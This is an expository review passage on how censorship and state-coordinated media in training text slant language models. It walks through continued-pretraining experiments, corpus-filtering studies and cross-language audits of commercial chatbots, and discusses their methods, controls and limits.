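Nobody seems to have repeated the original experiment by pretraining a modern language model on each of the two encyclopedias. Yang and Roberts expected similar differences in early language models such as BERT and ERNIE, but did not test this. Later researchers have used the encyclopedias to train classifiers that judge chatbots' answers, and Yang and Roberts have worked with Waight to study state media in large language models. Because these experiments differ from the original, they can't confirm the 2021 effect sizes.

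*Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024), for example, cites the 2021 experiment to argue that current Chinese models are unsuitable for evaluating a society's values. That conclusion goes much too far, because a large model learns from many sources besides Baidu Baike, often in several languages, and its developers train it further before releasing it. The experiment is a good reason to test such a model for the same slant, but it doesn't show that the model has it.

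## Train with and without the text in question

The two encyclopedias that Yang and Roberts compared differ in length, authors and style as well as in censorship. Researchers who control the training can avoid this problem by training two models with the same design and settings on the same text, except that only one gets the text in question. Any difference between the models must come from that text or from randomness in training, and repeating the training shows how large the random part is. Such comparisons are the strongest evidence available that a particular kind of text changes a model.

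Adding text takes much less computing than removing it. Researchers can continue pretraining a finished open model on extra documents, which may need only one graphics processor. They can't remove a document from a finished model, because training on it changed the same weights as training on everything else. To study removal, they have to train a new model from the start without the text, and usually another one with it. Researchers have therefore tested political text mostly by adding it. The best removal experiments concern text that corpus builders dropped for other reasons, such as copyright or safety.

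### Adding state news to Llama 2

In the third of their six studies, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13b, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. Its original training text included very little Chinese, so it had probably seen almost no Chinese state-coordinated media. They prepared three collections of Chinese text:

- **Scripted news:** newspaper articles that the central government had scripted.
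- **Non-scripted news:** other articles from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length.
- **General web text:** pages from CulturaX of similar length, leaving out any that shared much wording with state-coordinated media.

They trained a separate copy of Llama 2 on each collection, in 1,000 steps of 64 examples, and saved the model every 100 steps. Each example was at most 512 tokens long, so the 64,000 examples totaled at most 33 million tokens. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added weights. They then gave each saved model the same short post-training on 6,706 instructions with answers, mostly in English, so that it could respond to questions.

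The test had 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a Llama 2 model that had received the same post-training but no extra Chinese text, and chose the answer more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra text had no effect, each model's answer should be chosen about half the time.

After only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. With 144 questions, the margin of error is about 6.5 percentage points, so the choice of questions can't explain the result. The margin doesn't cover randomness in training, because only one model was trained on each collection in the main experiment.

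A win rate shows how often the answers became more favourable, but not by how much, so a model that added one kind word to every answer could win every comparison. Waight and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate each answer separately, and scripted news again produced the largest increase in positive answers. Some answers changed completely. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said that it is. After training on 64,000 examples of scripted news, the model called China "a democratic country". The model trained on non-scripted news called the system a hybrid, and the one trained on general web text still called China autocratic.

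The answers on whether local elections are fair were less consistent. The original model already called them fair "to a certain extent", and the one trained on general web text called them fair without reservation. The model trained on non-scripted news also called them fair but listed several problems. The average over 144 questions is much more reliable than any of these examples.

### What the comparison collections show

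All three collections made the answers more favourable to the Chinese government, though scripted news had the strongest effect. Some of the 80% therefore comes from training on Chinese text in general rather than from government scripts.

Non-scripted news is the most useful comparison because it comes from the same newspapers and years as the scripted news. Its effect was weaker than that of scripted news, which suggests that the scripts themselves matter, not just their subjects. The match is only approximate because the topics were as broad as "local politics". The researchers also dropped the 12.7% of scripted articles they could not match, so the rest don't represent all scripted news.

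Censorship affects all three collections. The general web text leaves out pages that closely match official wording, but most of it probably still comes from people writing under Chinese censorship. A fourth collection, of Taiwanese news in Simplified characters, would have shown how a model behaves when it learns from Chinese-language political news that Beijing doesn't control. Without it, the experiment compares different degrees of state influence but can't measure the full effect of that influence.

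The same training changed answers about China much more than answers about other countries, and answers in Chinese more than answers in English. Among the other languages tested, the effect was largest in Traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean, which is also their order by number of tokens shared with Simplified Chinese. The effect was weaker in Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. Gaber and colleagues' results for facts followed a similar pattern. A developer who tests a model only in English could therefore miss most of the slant that Chinese state media adds.

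### From continued training to a real model

Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, and reached the same conclusions, including about other languages. Training fewer added parameters with LoRA made little difference. But when they translated the post-training instructions into Chinese, scripted news had a smaller effect. Developers of commercial models often do a lot of post-training in Chinese, which may hide or undo some of the slant.

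Continued training differs from training a model from scratch in ways that probably exaggerate the effect:

- The scripted news came last, and text that a model sees late in training tends to influence it more.
- During the extra training, the model saw nothing but scripted news, whereas only 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX matched state-coordinated media.
- Llama 2 had learned from so little Chinese text that the new articles had little to compete with.

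Other differences work in the opposite direction. CulturaX contains over 3.1 million matching documents, while the experiment used 41,517 scripted articles. LoRA may also limit how far a model can change. Nobody knows the net effect of these differences, so the 80% is not an estimate for any commercial model. Waight and colleagues fairly describe the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism. It shows that even a small amount of state news can slant a model's answers.

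Because the researchers only added articles, the experiment can't show what a model loses when a censor deletes text.

### Text that word filters remove

Corpus builders routinely delete most of what they collect. C4, an English corpus that Google researchers made from the April 2019 Common Crawl, keeps 156 billion of the 1.4 trillion tokens in that crawl's English text. One of its filters drops every page that contains any word on a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them.

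*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version that skipped this filter. The filter had removed about 8% of the pages, reducing them from 395 million to 365 million, but 21% of the tokens. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. Long pages have more chances to contain a listed word, so a censor who deletes by keyword would probably remove long, detailed articles more often than short ones.

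In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics, and the removed pages included discussions of same-sex marriage laws. The filter also removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. A program trained on tweets labeled the dialects, so the figures are approximate, but labeling errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

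The filter kept 58% of the African American English pages and 93.8% of the White-aligned ones. This cut the ratio of African American English pages to White-aligned pages by almost 40%, although the filter's makers only wanted to remove offensive language. Dodge and colleagues expected models trained on C4 to do badly on text by and about the affected groups, but they didn't test this by training models with and without the filter.

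Filtering by website can cause similar accidents. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a corpus that excludes 4.6 million web domains, mainly to remove fraud and adult content. The paper reports that common lists of such domains also included popular blogging platforms. In a country with a controlled press, people may use blogs to publish what newspapers can't, so a developer who used one of those lists could remove uncensored writing by mistake.

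*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) measured how filtering training data affects models. It found that removing toxic text made models produce less of it but also made them worse at recognising it. Later fine-tuning reduced these effects but did not eliminate them. Similarly, a model trained on little criticism of a government may produce less of it and be worse at recognising it. Eddie Yang's results for AI censors fit this pattern.

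### Websites that refuse crawlers

Website owners can ask AI companies not to collect their pages by listing the companies' crawlers in a file called robots.txt. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) used these requests to test what happens when a corpus loses many of its best-known sources at once.

The researchers started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and made a second version without any site that refused AI crawlers as of January 2025. This removed 8% of the tokens, much of it news, science and medical information. For a third version, they also excluded 1,158 news sites, which removed about another 4%. They then trained a separate model with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens from each version.

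The average score on ten general tests was 42.5% with all the text, 42.8% without the sites that refused crawlers, and 42.6% without the news sites as well. The 0.3-point rise from the first to the second came entirely from Winogrande, a test of common sense, where the score rose from 52.2% to 57.5%. The average on the other nine tests fell from 41.4% to 41.1%. Neither change means much, and the 52.2% on Winogrande is barely better than guessing, because each question has only two possible answers.

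Other tests had the same problem. All three models scored just over 20% on a test with five options per question, and about 32% on one with four. The score of a model already close to guessing can't fall much further, so these results are weaker evidence of "no harm" than the averages suggest. The tests on which the models did well are more informative. Accuracy on easy science questions, for instance, fell only from 70.0% to 69.1%.

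Fan and colleagues did find losses on more specific tests. The model trained without the sites that refused crawlers was worse at answering questions about facts from tables and lists, and at rejecting false statements written to fool language models. On 1,000 questions about *New York Times* articles, its accuracy fell from 28.9% to 27.5%, a difference of 14 questions that could easily be due to chance.

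Copies on other sites probably explain why the loss was so small. In the full corpus, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 tokens or words with a *New York Times* page. Removing the newspaper's own site left about three quarters of these matches (0.267% of documents), often because another site had republished the article. A censor who can order every domestic site to delete a story would leave far fewer copies.

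The loss of medical knowledge was clearer, but only after more training. The researchers trained a model on 1.6 trillion tokens without the sites that refused crawlers, then on another 100 billion. When they put the medical sites back for this last stage, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.0% on a set of medical research questions and from 44.5% to 46.9% on a set of health and science claims. In a much shorter run, the first score had not improved and the second had risen by only 0.6 points. Some losses may therefore not show up in small experiments but appear in a model with more training.

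### Removing one subject

The most thorough removal experiment concerns biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing knowledge related to biological weapons from the training text would keep a model from acquiring it. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using all the text for some models and filtered versions of it for others.

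Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to the subject. This took out 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. Much of this text must have been harmless, because the researchers preferred removing too much to missing something.

The filtered models knew much less about the subject. They did no better than guessing when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. The researchers found no loss on tests of other subjects, of reading or of common sense. The table compares these results with those of the other experiment.

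| Experiment | Model size | Text removed | Removed subject | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, sites that refuse crawlers | 1.5 billion | 8% of tokens | *New York Times* questions: 28.9% to 27.5% | 42.5% to 42.8% |
| Fan and colleagues, news sites as well | 1.5 billion | About 12% of tokens | *New York Times* questions: 28.9% to 27.3% | 42.5% to 42.6% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, strictest filter | 6.9 billion | 8.42% of main-stage documents, 9.36% of final-stage documents | No better than guessing without seeing the options | No loss found |

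The two teams removed similar amounts of text but got very different results on the removed subject. Fan and colleagues removed particular websites, and other sites still covered the same events. O'Brien and colleagues removed the subject wherever it appeared. The effect on a model's knowledge of a subject therefore depends less on how much text is removed than on whether the remaining text contains the same information.

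On the original four-option test for missing knowledge, always choosing the longest answer gave 46% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. An auditor who uses multiple-choice questions to look for censored facts needs to take the same precaution, or a model may appear to have learned facts that were missing from its training text.

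The filtered models were also hard to teach the missing knowledge, even with up to 305 million tokens of text about the subject. Another method suppresses a subject after pretraining by scrambling how the model processes it. Models that relied on this method quickly regained the knowledge, even when the further training used unrelated Wikipedia articles. The filtered models could still understand and use a fact about the subject when a passage in the question contained it.

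Slant seems to take much less text to change. The 6,400 examples in the Llama 2 experiment came to at most 3.3 million tokens, about a ninetieth of the text that failed to restore the missing biology. The comparison is rough, because the models and tests were different and a very small shift can show up in a win rate. But it fits the suspicion of O'Brien and colleagues that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small part of its training text, but not for general tendencies such as being toxic or following certain principles. Political slant looks more like a general tendency. If so, a developer could correct a censored model's slant with far less text than it would take to restore the missing facts.

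O'Brien and colleagues also had another language model rewrite the biology papers with errors, and they included the rewritten papers in the final stage of training. Adding these false documents did not make the models clearly more ignorant than filtering alone did, and it often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology writing helped the models guess, and that errors inserted separately into each document did not create a coherent false belief. Krestnikov's results also suggest that errors mislead a model more when they are consistent. Scripted news repeats the same account in many newspapers, so it may be more likely than these documents to create false beliefs.

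### Removing one side of a subject

None of these experiments removed politically censored text. Oji and colleagues' 2026 experiment with Persian text is the closest in method, but like the biology filter, it removed whole subjects regardless of viewpoint, whereas a political censor usually removes criticism and leaves the official account.

The results on general ability apply best to censorship. Two teams removed at least 8% of a corpus and saw almost no change on general tests, and deleting political criticism would normally remove far less. However, both teams worked with English and trained every model on the same number of tokens, which O'Brien and colleagues did by repeating some of the remaining text. The experiments tested the loss of certain kinds of text, but not a shortage of text overall. In a language with few web pages, a block that discourages people from writing, whatever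 the topic, could do harm that neither experiment would detect.

The results on missing facts apply only partly to censorship. They confirm that a model can fail to learn a subject while remaining good at everything else. But the biology filter was much more thorough than national censorship can be, because a national censor can't delete foreign pages. A model trained on text from around the world should therefore lose less than the filtered models did, except on local subjects that hardly anyone abroad wrote about.

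A model trained on censored text may also fail differently from one that has read nothing about the subject, because it can learn the official account instead. Suppose a test question has four options: the true answer, the official one and two other false ones. A model that has read nothing about the subject should be right about 25% of the time. One that has read only the official account will choose the official answer most of the time and score well below 25%. An auditor should therefore record which wrong answers a model gives as well as how many.

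The removal experiments provide the least evidence about slant. By the keep-rate formula, a filter that removes both sides of a dispute at the same rate doesn't change the balance between them. The biology results don't show how a model would describe a protest if it were trained only on the government's account.

A direct test wouldn't require anyone to recover deleted pages. Researchers could start with uncensored Chinese text from outside the mainland, convert it to Simplified characters, and delete what a mainland censor would. They could then train four models from scratch:

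| | No state news added | State news added |
|---|---|---|
| **Criticism kept** | Model A | Model B |
| **Criticism deleted** | Model C | Model D |

Comparing A with C would show the effect of deletion, and comparing A with B would show the effect of addition. Model D would show whether deletion and addition together do more harm than their separate effects suggest. The researchers would have to replace the deleted text with neutral text so that all four models trained on the same amount. A fifth model, trained without an equal number of randomly chosen pages about the same events, would show whether it matters that the deleted pages were critical. The models would need enough Chinese text to answer questions much more accurately than by guessing. O'Brien and colleagues have shown that an experiment of roughly this kind, with models of 6.9 billion parameters, is feasible outside the largest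 companies.

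## Test finished models in different languages and scripts

The training text of commercial models is secret, so outsiders can't remove part of it and retrain the model. They can still ask the finished model the same question in two languages or scripts, one with a lot of censored text and one with less, and compare the answers. This should work because a model relies mostly on text in the language of the question, as the retraining of Llama 2 also suggested. If censorship has changed what people write in one language, the answers should differ on censored subjects and hardly differ on harmless ones.

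A difference between a model's answers in two languages or scripts doesn't show which answer is closer to what uncensored writers would have written. Languages also differ in many ways besides censorship, so the strength of the evidence depends on how well the test controls for those differences.

### The same question in two scripts

Ahmed and colleagues largely avoided the problem of translation by comparing Simplified with Traditional Chinese. "Tell me about Taiwan" is 告诉我关于台湾的事 in Simplified characters and 告訴我關於台灣的事 in Traditional ones. The words and grammar are the same. Only four of the nine characters differ, but computers store those under different codes, so a model can tell the scripts apart.

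The researchers asked about 1,147 sensitive subjects in this form: 582 keywords that trigger censorship on the Chinese internet, 500 names from a US congressional commission's database of political prisoners, and 65 hand-picked subjects, such as Taiwan, Buddhism and Donald Trump. As a control, they asked about 491 random nouns with no political meaning. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they asked seven models each question ten times in each script. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

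They then asked everything again in English, telling the model to answer in one script or the other. This tested whether the gap between the scripts came only from the script of the question or also from the script of the answer.

The study compares the replies in four ways. It counts refusals. It uses a program to score how positive, negative and neutral each reply is, then adds the positive and negative scores to measure strength of opinion. This sum should be lower in Simplified Chinese if censorship has suppressed opinions. The study also trains embeddings on the replies and measures how close the subjects are to 70 positive and 70 negative adjectives. Finally, it uses a classifier that the researchers built.

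### CensorshipDetector

The classifier, CensorshipDetector, gives a Chinese text a score from 0 (uncensored) to 1 (censored). Ahmed and colleagues trained it to tell 587,819 Baidu Baike articles from the articles in Chinese Wikipedia. It classified 99.98% of new encyclopedia articles correctly. That accuracy is suspiciously high, since most articles in either encyclopedia have nothing to do with politics. It suggests that the classifier also learned differences in style or layout.

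A test on news articles is therefore more informative. The classifier labelled 93% of 3,007 articles from Chinese state media as censored and 87% of 2,032 articles from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* as uncensored, an overall accuracy of 91%. This shows that it can recognise state news, although it can't determine whether a censor changed a particular text.

Errors at these rates would make a real gap look smaller. Let $c$ be the share of replies that resemble state media. The classifier then labels this share as censored:

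$$0.93c + 0.13(1-c) = 0.13 + 0.80c$$

If $c$ is 30% in one script and 40% in the other, the classifier gives 37% and 45%, a gap of 8 points instead of 10.

This holds only if the classifier makes the same errors in both scripts, which it may not. The researchers converted the Traditional replies to Simplified characters before scoring them, but conversion doesn't change the choice of words. "Software", for example, is *ruanjian* on the mainland and *ruanti* in Taiwan. Many Wikipedia authors are Taiwanese, so the classifier may treat Taiwanese vocabulary as a sign of uncensored text. The random nouns provide a check, because a gap caused by vocabulary alone should appear there too.

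### What the seven models' replies showed

The table gives the number of models, out of seven, with a statistically significant difference between the scripts (a p-value below 0.05).

| Measure | Chinese question, sensitive subjects | Chinese question, random nouns | English question, sensitive subjects | English question, random nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 6 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Strength of opinion | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
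| CensorshipDetector | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Embeddings | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total, out of 28 | 17 | 8 | 15 | 13 |

More models differ between Simplified and Traditional Chinese in their refusals than in any other measure, but this is weak evidence of censorship. Ahmed and colleagues counted differences in either direction, and most models refused more often in Traditional Chinese. On questions in Chinese, Gemini 1.5 Flash refused 4,392 times in Traditional and 2,665 times in Simplified, while GPT-4o refused 524 times in Traditional and 726 times in Simplified. Sexual subjects drew the most refusals. Uneven safety training could easily explain these results.

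When the questions were in Chinese, CensorshipDetector labelled significantly more Simplified replies than Traditional ones as censored for GPT-4o, both Gemini models and Llama 3.2. GPT-4o and the Gemini models showed no such difference on the random nouns, so Taiwanese vocabulary can't explain their results. Llama 3.2 did show one, and it was also much worse at writing Traditional Chinese. When told in English which script to use, it failed 975 times in Traditional and 22 times in Simplified. Many of the failures were Chinese written in Latin letters. For the two Claude models, the classifier labelled many Traditional replies as censored and almost no Simplified ones, the reverse of the prediction.

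The positive and negative scores are more useful separately, because strength of opinion is high for both praise and criticism. With questions in Chinese, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more positive in Simplified than in Traditional about subjects that support the government, such as Xi Jinping, and less positive about dissidents. Censorship would produce this pattern, but a general tendency to write blander replies in Simplified would not.

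The embeddings add little. When the questions were in Chinese, GPT-4o and both Claude models showed the expected difference, but the Claude models also showed it on the random nouns.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that every model shows some censorship bias, and that asking in English reduces the bias without removing it. But with English questions, they found 13 significant differences for the random nouns and 15 for the sensitive subjects, so much of the remaining difference may be unrelated to censorship.

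Counts of significant results are a crude guide because there were fewer nouns, which made a real difference in them easier to miss. The tests also seem to treat ten replies to the same question as independent, which would make the p-values too small. A stricter reading would ignore refusals and any measure on which the nouns also differed. That still leaves evidence for five of the seven models when the questions are in Chinese, all except Llama 3.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

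### Traditional Chinese is not a neutral baseline

One objection, which also applies to Yang and Roberts's comparison of encyclopedias, is that some of the gap would exist without censorship. Many people in Taiwan and Hong Kong have their own reasons to dislike the Chinese Communist Party, such as Beijing's claim to Taiwan. Comparing replies about the random nouns doesn't show how much of the gap on Xi Jinping comes from such differences of opinion, because Taiwanese and mainland writers write much the same about a spoon.

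Ahmed and colleagues accept that cultural differences and unequal amounts of text could contribute to the gap, and that Chinese speakers abroad use both scripts. Text in both scripts is also a mix of censored and uncensored writing. Singapore uses Simplified characters, and people in Hong Kong, who write in Traditional characters, have had more reason to censor themselves since the national security law of 2020. This mixing should make the measured gap smaller than the gap between fully censored and fully uncensored text, while differences of opinion should make it larger, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

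Ahmed and colleagues point out that the cause of the gap matters less to users, because they get different answers either way. But a developer who wants to correct the gap needs to know the cause. If Taiwanese opinion produced it, adding more Taiwanese text would replace one region's view with another's.

A better control would use subjects on which Taiwanese and mainland writers disagree but which censors mostly ignore, such as the merits of each other's food and universities. If a model's answers in the two scripts differed as much on these subjects as on censored ones, censorship wouldn't be needed to explain the difference. An auditor could also score the answers for factual accuracy instead of tone, because facts such as soldiers killing people in Beijing in June 1989 don't depend on regional opinion.

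### Phrases that commercial models have memorised

A gap between two languages doesn't prove that a model learned from state media. Waight and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in the second of their six studies. Models sometimes memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so a model that can complete a distinctive phrase from state media was probably trained on that phrase.

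They selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated media from the rest of CulturaX, and a similar number that were typical of other Chinese web pages. The state phrases included slogans about Xi Jinping's doctrine. The others included standard notices such as a news site's statement that publishing an article doesn't mean endorsing it. The researchers gave each model the first ten words and compared its continuation with the real one. They counted the phrase as memorised if

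$$\frac{\text{number of characters to insert, delete or replace}}{\text{length of the longer text}} < 0.4$$

For two endings of 20 characters, that allows up to seven changes.

Five commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases. They completed the ordinary phrases no more often, even though many of those were notices that appear very often on websites. The state phrases were also less predictable on average, so they were not simply easier to guess.

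The researchers deliberately chose phrases that recur in many articles, so the percentages don't measure the share of state media that a model has memorised. A model could also have picked up a slogan from a company's website rather than a newspaper. To address this, the researchers tested the models on three-sentence passages picked at random from scripted articles printed in many newspapers, and reached the same conclusion. The study is good evidence that these models saw state-coordinated text, but it can't show that the text affected their answers.

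### Questions in Chinese and English

In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English about political leaders, institutions and systems, such as whether a country's parliament is a "rubber stamp". Nine research assistants fluent in Chinese then saw the two answers to each question side by side and chose the one more favourable to the country, institution or leader.

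The assistants saw both answers in the same language, so they couldn't tell from the language which answer came from the Chinese question. About half of the comparisons were in English, with the Chinese answer translated, and the rest were in Chinese, with the English answer translated.

For the 70 questions about China, the assistants chose the Chinese-prompted answer 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions about other countries, they chose it 52.8% of the time, no different from guessing. But most assistants preferred the Chinese-prompted answer on some of these questions and the English-prompted one on others, so the 52.8% average doesn't show that language made no difference for other countries.

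To test more models, the researchers wrote 828 questions about six countries and used a language model as the judge. The answer to the Chinese question was more favourable to China in these shares of the comparisons:

| Developer | Smaller or older model | Larger or newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet, 68.8% | Claude Opus, 88.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5, 72.6% | GPT-4o, 84.0% |

Each company's more capable model had the larger gap. Ahmed and colleagues likewise advise users to choose smaller models. Greater capability therefore doesn't seem to remove the gap, perhaps because a larger model learns the patterns of each language more closely.

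Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when the question was in Chinese. In comparisons for these two countries, the judge preferred the Chinese-prompted answer between 53.5% and 77.8% of the time. There was no clear pattern for the United States or the United Kingdom.

### Questions that people actually ask

Researchers tend to write blunt questions that few people would type into a chatbot, such as whether Xi Jinping is a dictator. For the fifth study, Waight and colleagues instead used real questions that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. They took 822 from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model they tested was again more favourable in Chinese than in English.

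The researchers estimate that about 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat began with a question about Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 of these, 46 users wanted ChatGPT to write something, typically a school essay or a document for work, and 29 wanted information or an opinion, including one who asked how to evaluate Li Keqiang, a former premier. Official wording may therefore reach more readers through essays and reports than through direct answers, and some of that writing could end up on the web.

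### The same pattern in 37 countries

If control of the press causes the gap, the gap should also appear in other countries with a controlled press and be absent where the press is free. The sixth study tests this in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of an official language. This criterion excludes languages like Spanish and Arabic, in which a model learns from the press of many countries.

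Waight and colleagues asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries, about 134 for each, in the local language and in English. They compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's press, the more often the local-language answer was more favourable than the English one. Six of the countries, including Turkmenistan, Vietnam and Türkiye, were in the index's worst category. For countries with the freest press, such as Norway and Estonia, the two Claude models showed almost no gap between languages, and the GPT models' local-language answers were sometimes less favourable than their English ones.

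The researchers also asked 30 questions about the United States and China in each of the 37 languages. The answers generally did not vary with press freedom in the same way, so the main result isn't just a tendency to be nicer about every government in certain languages. The exception was that the models were also somewhat more favourable to China in the languages of less free countries.

The design fits some countries badly. It paired South Africa with Afrikaans and India with Hindi, but both countries have many newspapers in other languages. A national press freedom score may be a poor guide to the text from which a model learned Afrikaans or Hindi. Such mismatches should mostly add noise and weaken the correlation.

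### Results on newer models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and by then the companies had largely retired the models in it, according to the researchers' Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. The researchers therefore repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies on models from 2026 and published the results on a companion website.

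On that site, *Model Audit* covers nine newer models: GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and 4.3, and DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro. All nine were still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions when the question was in Chinese. The pattern across countries also remains. Messing (2026), a co-author of the paper, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and the local-language advantage in the newer models, across 38 countries including China. If the relationship is a straight line, press freedom accounts for about 79% of the variation in that advantage between countries. The chart in Good Authority shows the pattern clearly for GPT-5.5 alone.

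The new audits' numbers aren't strictly comparable with the paper's, because the audits leave out any question that a model refused in either language, while the paper counted refusals as answers, which usually lost the comparison. Leaving them out is reasonable, but it removes much of the evidence for some models. In the Chinese-English audit, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro 22.5%. GPT-5.5 refused only 2.5% of the questions in the *Cross-National Audit*, so refusals can hardly have affected its result there.

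Messing also reports that newer models complete far more of the state phrases than older ones. This fits earlier findings that larger models memorise more, but changes to the test may explain part of the increase. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the new models were told to continue the text without comment and could write up to 256 tokens, while the old ones were limited to 64. The researchers now also look for the real ending anywhere in the reply instead of only at its start, so a longer reply gives more chances of a match. Comparing state phrases with ordinary ones within each model is more reliable, and the newer models still complete state phrases at least as often as ordinary ones.

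Companies have released newer models since, so even these results are a few months behind. Nothing in them suggests that the gap was closing.

### A model can favour a government in both languages

The new audits also showed that comparing a model's answers across languages can miss a slant that appears in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer was more favourable to China than its English one in only 59% of comparisons. The gap was small because the English answers also praised China's political system, using official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy".

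To find such cases, the *Cross-Model Audit* compares different models' answers in the same language. It treats every combination of model and language as a player in a tournament and uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. Each player $i$ gets a strength $s_i$, and the probability that $i$'s answer is more favourable than $j$'s is

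$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

DeepSeek V4 Pro had about 40 times the odds of an average model, so its answer would be the more favourable one in about 98% of comparisons with such a model. A tournament only compares models with each other, so it can't reveal a slant that they all share. It also doesn't show whether a slant comes from the training text or from the developer's own restrictions.

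An auditor should therefore use both comparisons. A large gap between languages, combined with an ordinary ranking in English, suggests a slant specific to Chinese. A small gap, combined with a very high ranking in both languages, suggests that the whole model is slanted.

### Patriotism, translation and biased judges

People in any country may write more warmly about their own government, and this patriotism would make answers about China more favourable in Chinese even without state media. The sixth study is the best evidence against patriotism as a full explanation, since it should also make answers about Norway more favourable in Norwegian, and they weren't. Patriotism also doesn't explain why questions in Chinese produced more favourable answers about North Korea.

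Patriotism could still explain part of the gap. In the Llama 2 experiment, even general Chinese web text made the answers somewhat more favourable to China. People in countries with a controlled press may also support their governments more, or be less willing to criticise them in public, for other reasons that can't be separated from press control with only 37 data points. Commercial competition may matter too, because newspapers that compete for readers tend to publish more bad news.

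A model's English text about China includes a lot of foreign criticism, so English is not a neutral reference for these comparisons. Waight and colleagues repeated the 37-country study on a 30% sample of the questions, once with Spanish in place of English and once with Chinese. The results were similar, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese as the reference. Unusually harsh English text therefore can't explain the whole pattern.

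Each pair of answers appeared in both languages, which guards against a gap caused by translation making text sound warmer. The Chinese-prompted answer was translated in only half of the comparisons, so added warmth would help it in those and hurt it in the rest, where the other answer was translated. The questions may still have differed in tone, because a Chinese word for "autocrat" may be harsher or milder than the English one. But the researchers asked most of the same questions about other countries, and milder wording should have raised the share for those countries above 52.8% as well.

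A model may also write more vaguely in a language it knows less well, which could make its answers in languages like Turkmen and Tajik seem less critical. The researchers had GPT-4o translate questions into each language and back, and removed the languages it translated poorly. Small languages from countries with a much freer press, such as Estonian and Icelandic, provide a further check. They did not show the pro-government pattern seen in Turkmen.

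Models that judge answers may be biased, since they learned from similar text. The nine research assistants didn't have this problem, and their 75.3% for GPT-3.5 is close to the 72.6% that the model judge gave for a slightly different set of questions. Waight and colleagues also used a sample of human labels to correct the model judge's errors statistically, and the results hardly changed. Most of the newer audits average the judgments of six models from five companies. Ahmed and colleagues had no human judges, so their results depend more on the programs that scored the replies.

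None of these controls rules out that a model adapts its answers to its audience. Simplified characters suggest a reader from the mainland, and a model trained to please its users might soften criticism of Beijing for that reader even if it had learned equally from both scripts. An auditor could test this by stating in the question where the user lives. If a user in Taipei who writes in Simplified characters got the same answer as one in Shanghai, the script would be a more likely cause than the audience.

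A gap between languages can have a harmless cause. In a smaller study, Waight and colleagues asked models about official vaccine schedules and found signs that public health agencies also influence what they say in those agencies' national languages. Any institution that publishes a lot of consistent text in a language used mainly in one country could do the same. The argument that governments caused the political gap relies on all six studies together, and the researchers say no single one is decisive.

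### Why a gap can't separate deletion from propaganda

An audit of tone can't show whether deleted criticism or added praise made an answer more favourable, and comparing countries doesn't help much. Waight and colleagues replaced the press freedom index with separate measures of how often a government blocks political information online and how consistently the media spread a single political doctrine. Both measures gave results similar to the index's, as one would expect if the two practices usually occur together.

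The memorised phrases are evidence only of added text, because a model can't recite a passage that nobody published. Tests of false claims have the same limit. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested 11 chatbots in Mandarin and English on ten false claims that Chinese state media or pro-China users had spread. A chatbot that repeats one has probably learned or retrieved it, but that isn't evidence of what it failed to learn.

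Ahmed and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of deletion by choosing subjects that censors remove. But they measured the tone of the replies and their resemblance to Baidu Baike, which reflect both the removal of text and a preference for official sources. An auditor could instead list the arrest date, charge and sentence for each of the 500 political prisoners in their study, then count how many of these facts a model gives correctly in each script. Facts that appear only in the Traditional replies would suggest that they are missing from the Simplified training text, although the model may have learned them in both scripts and left them out of the Simplified reply.

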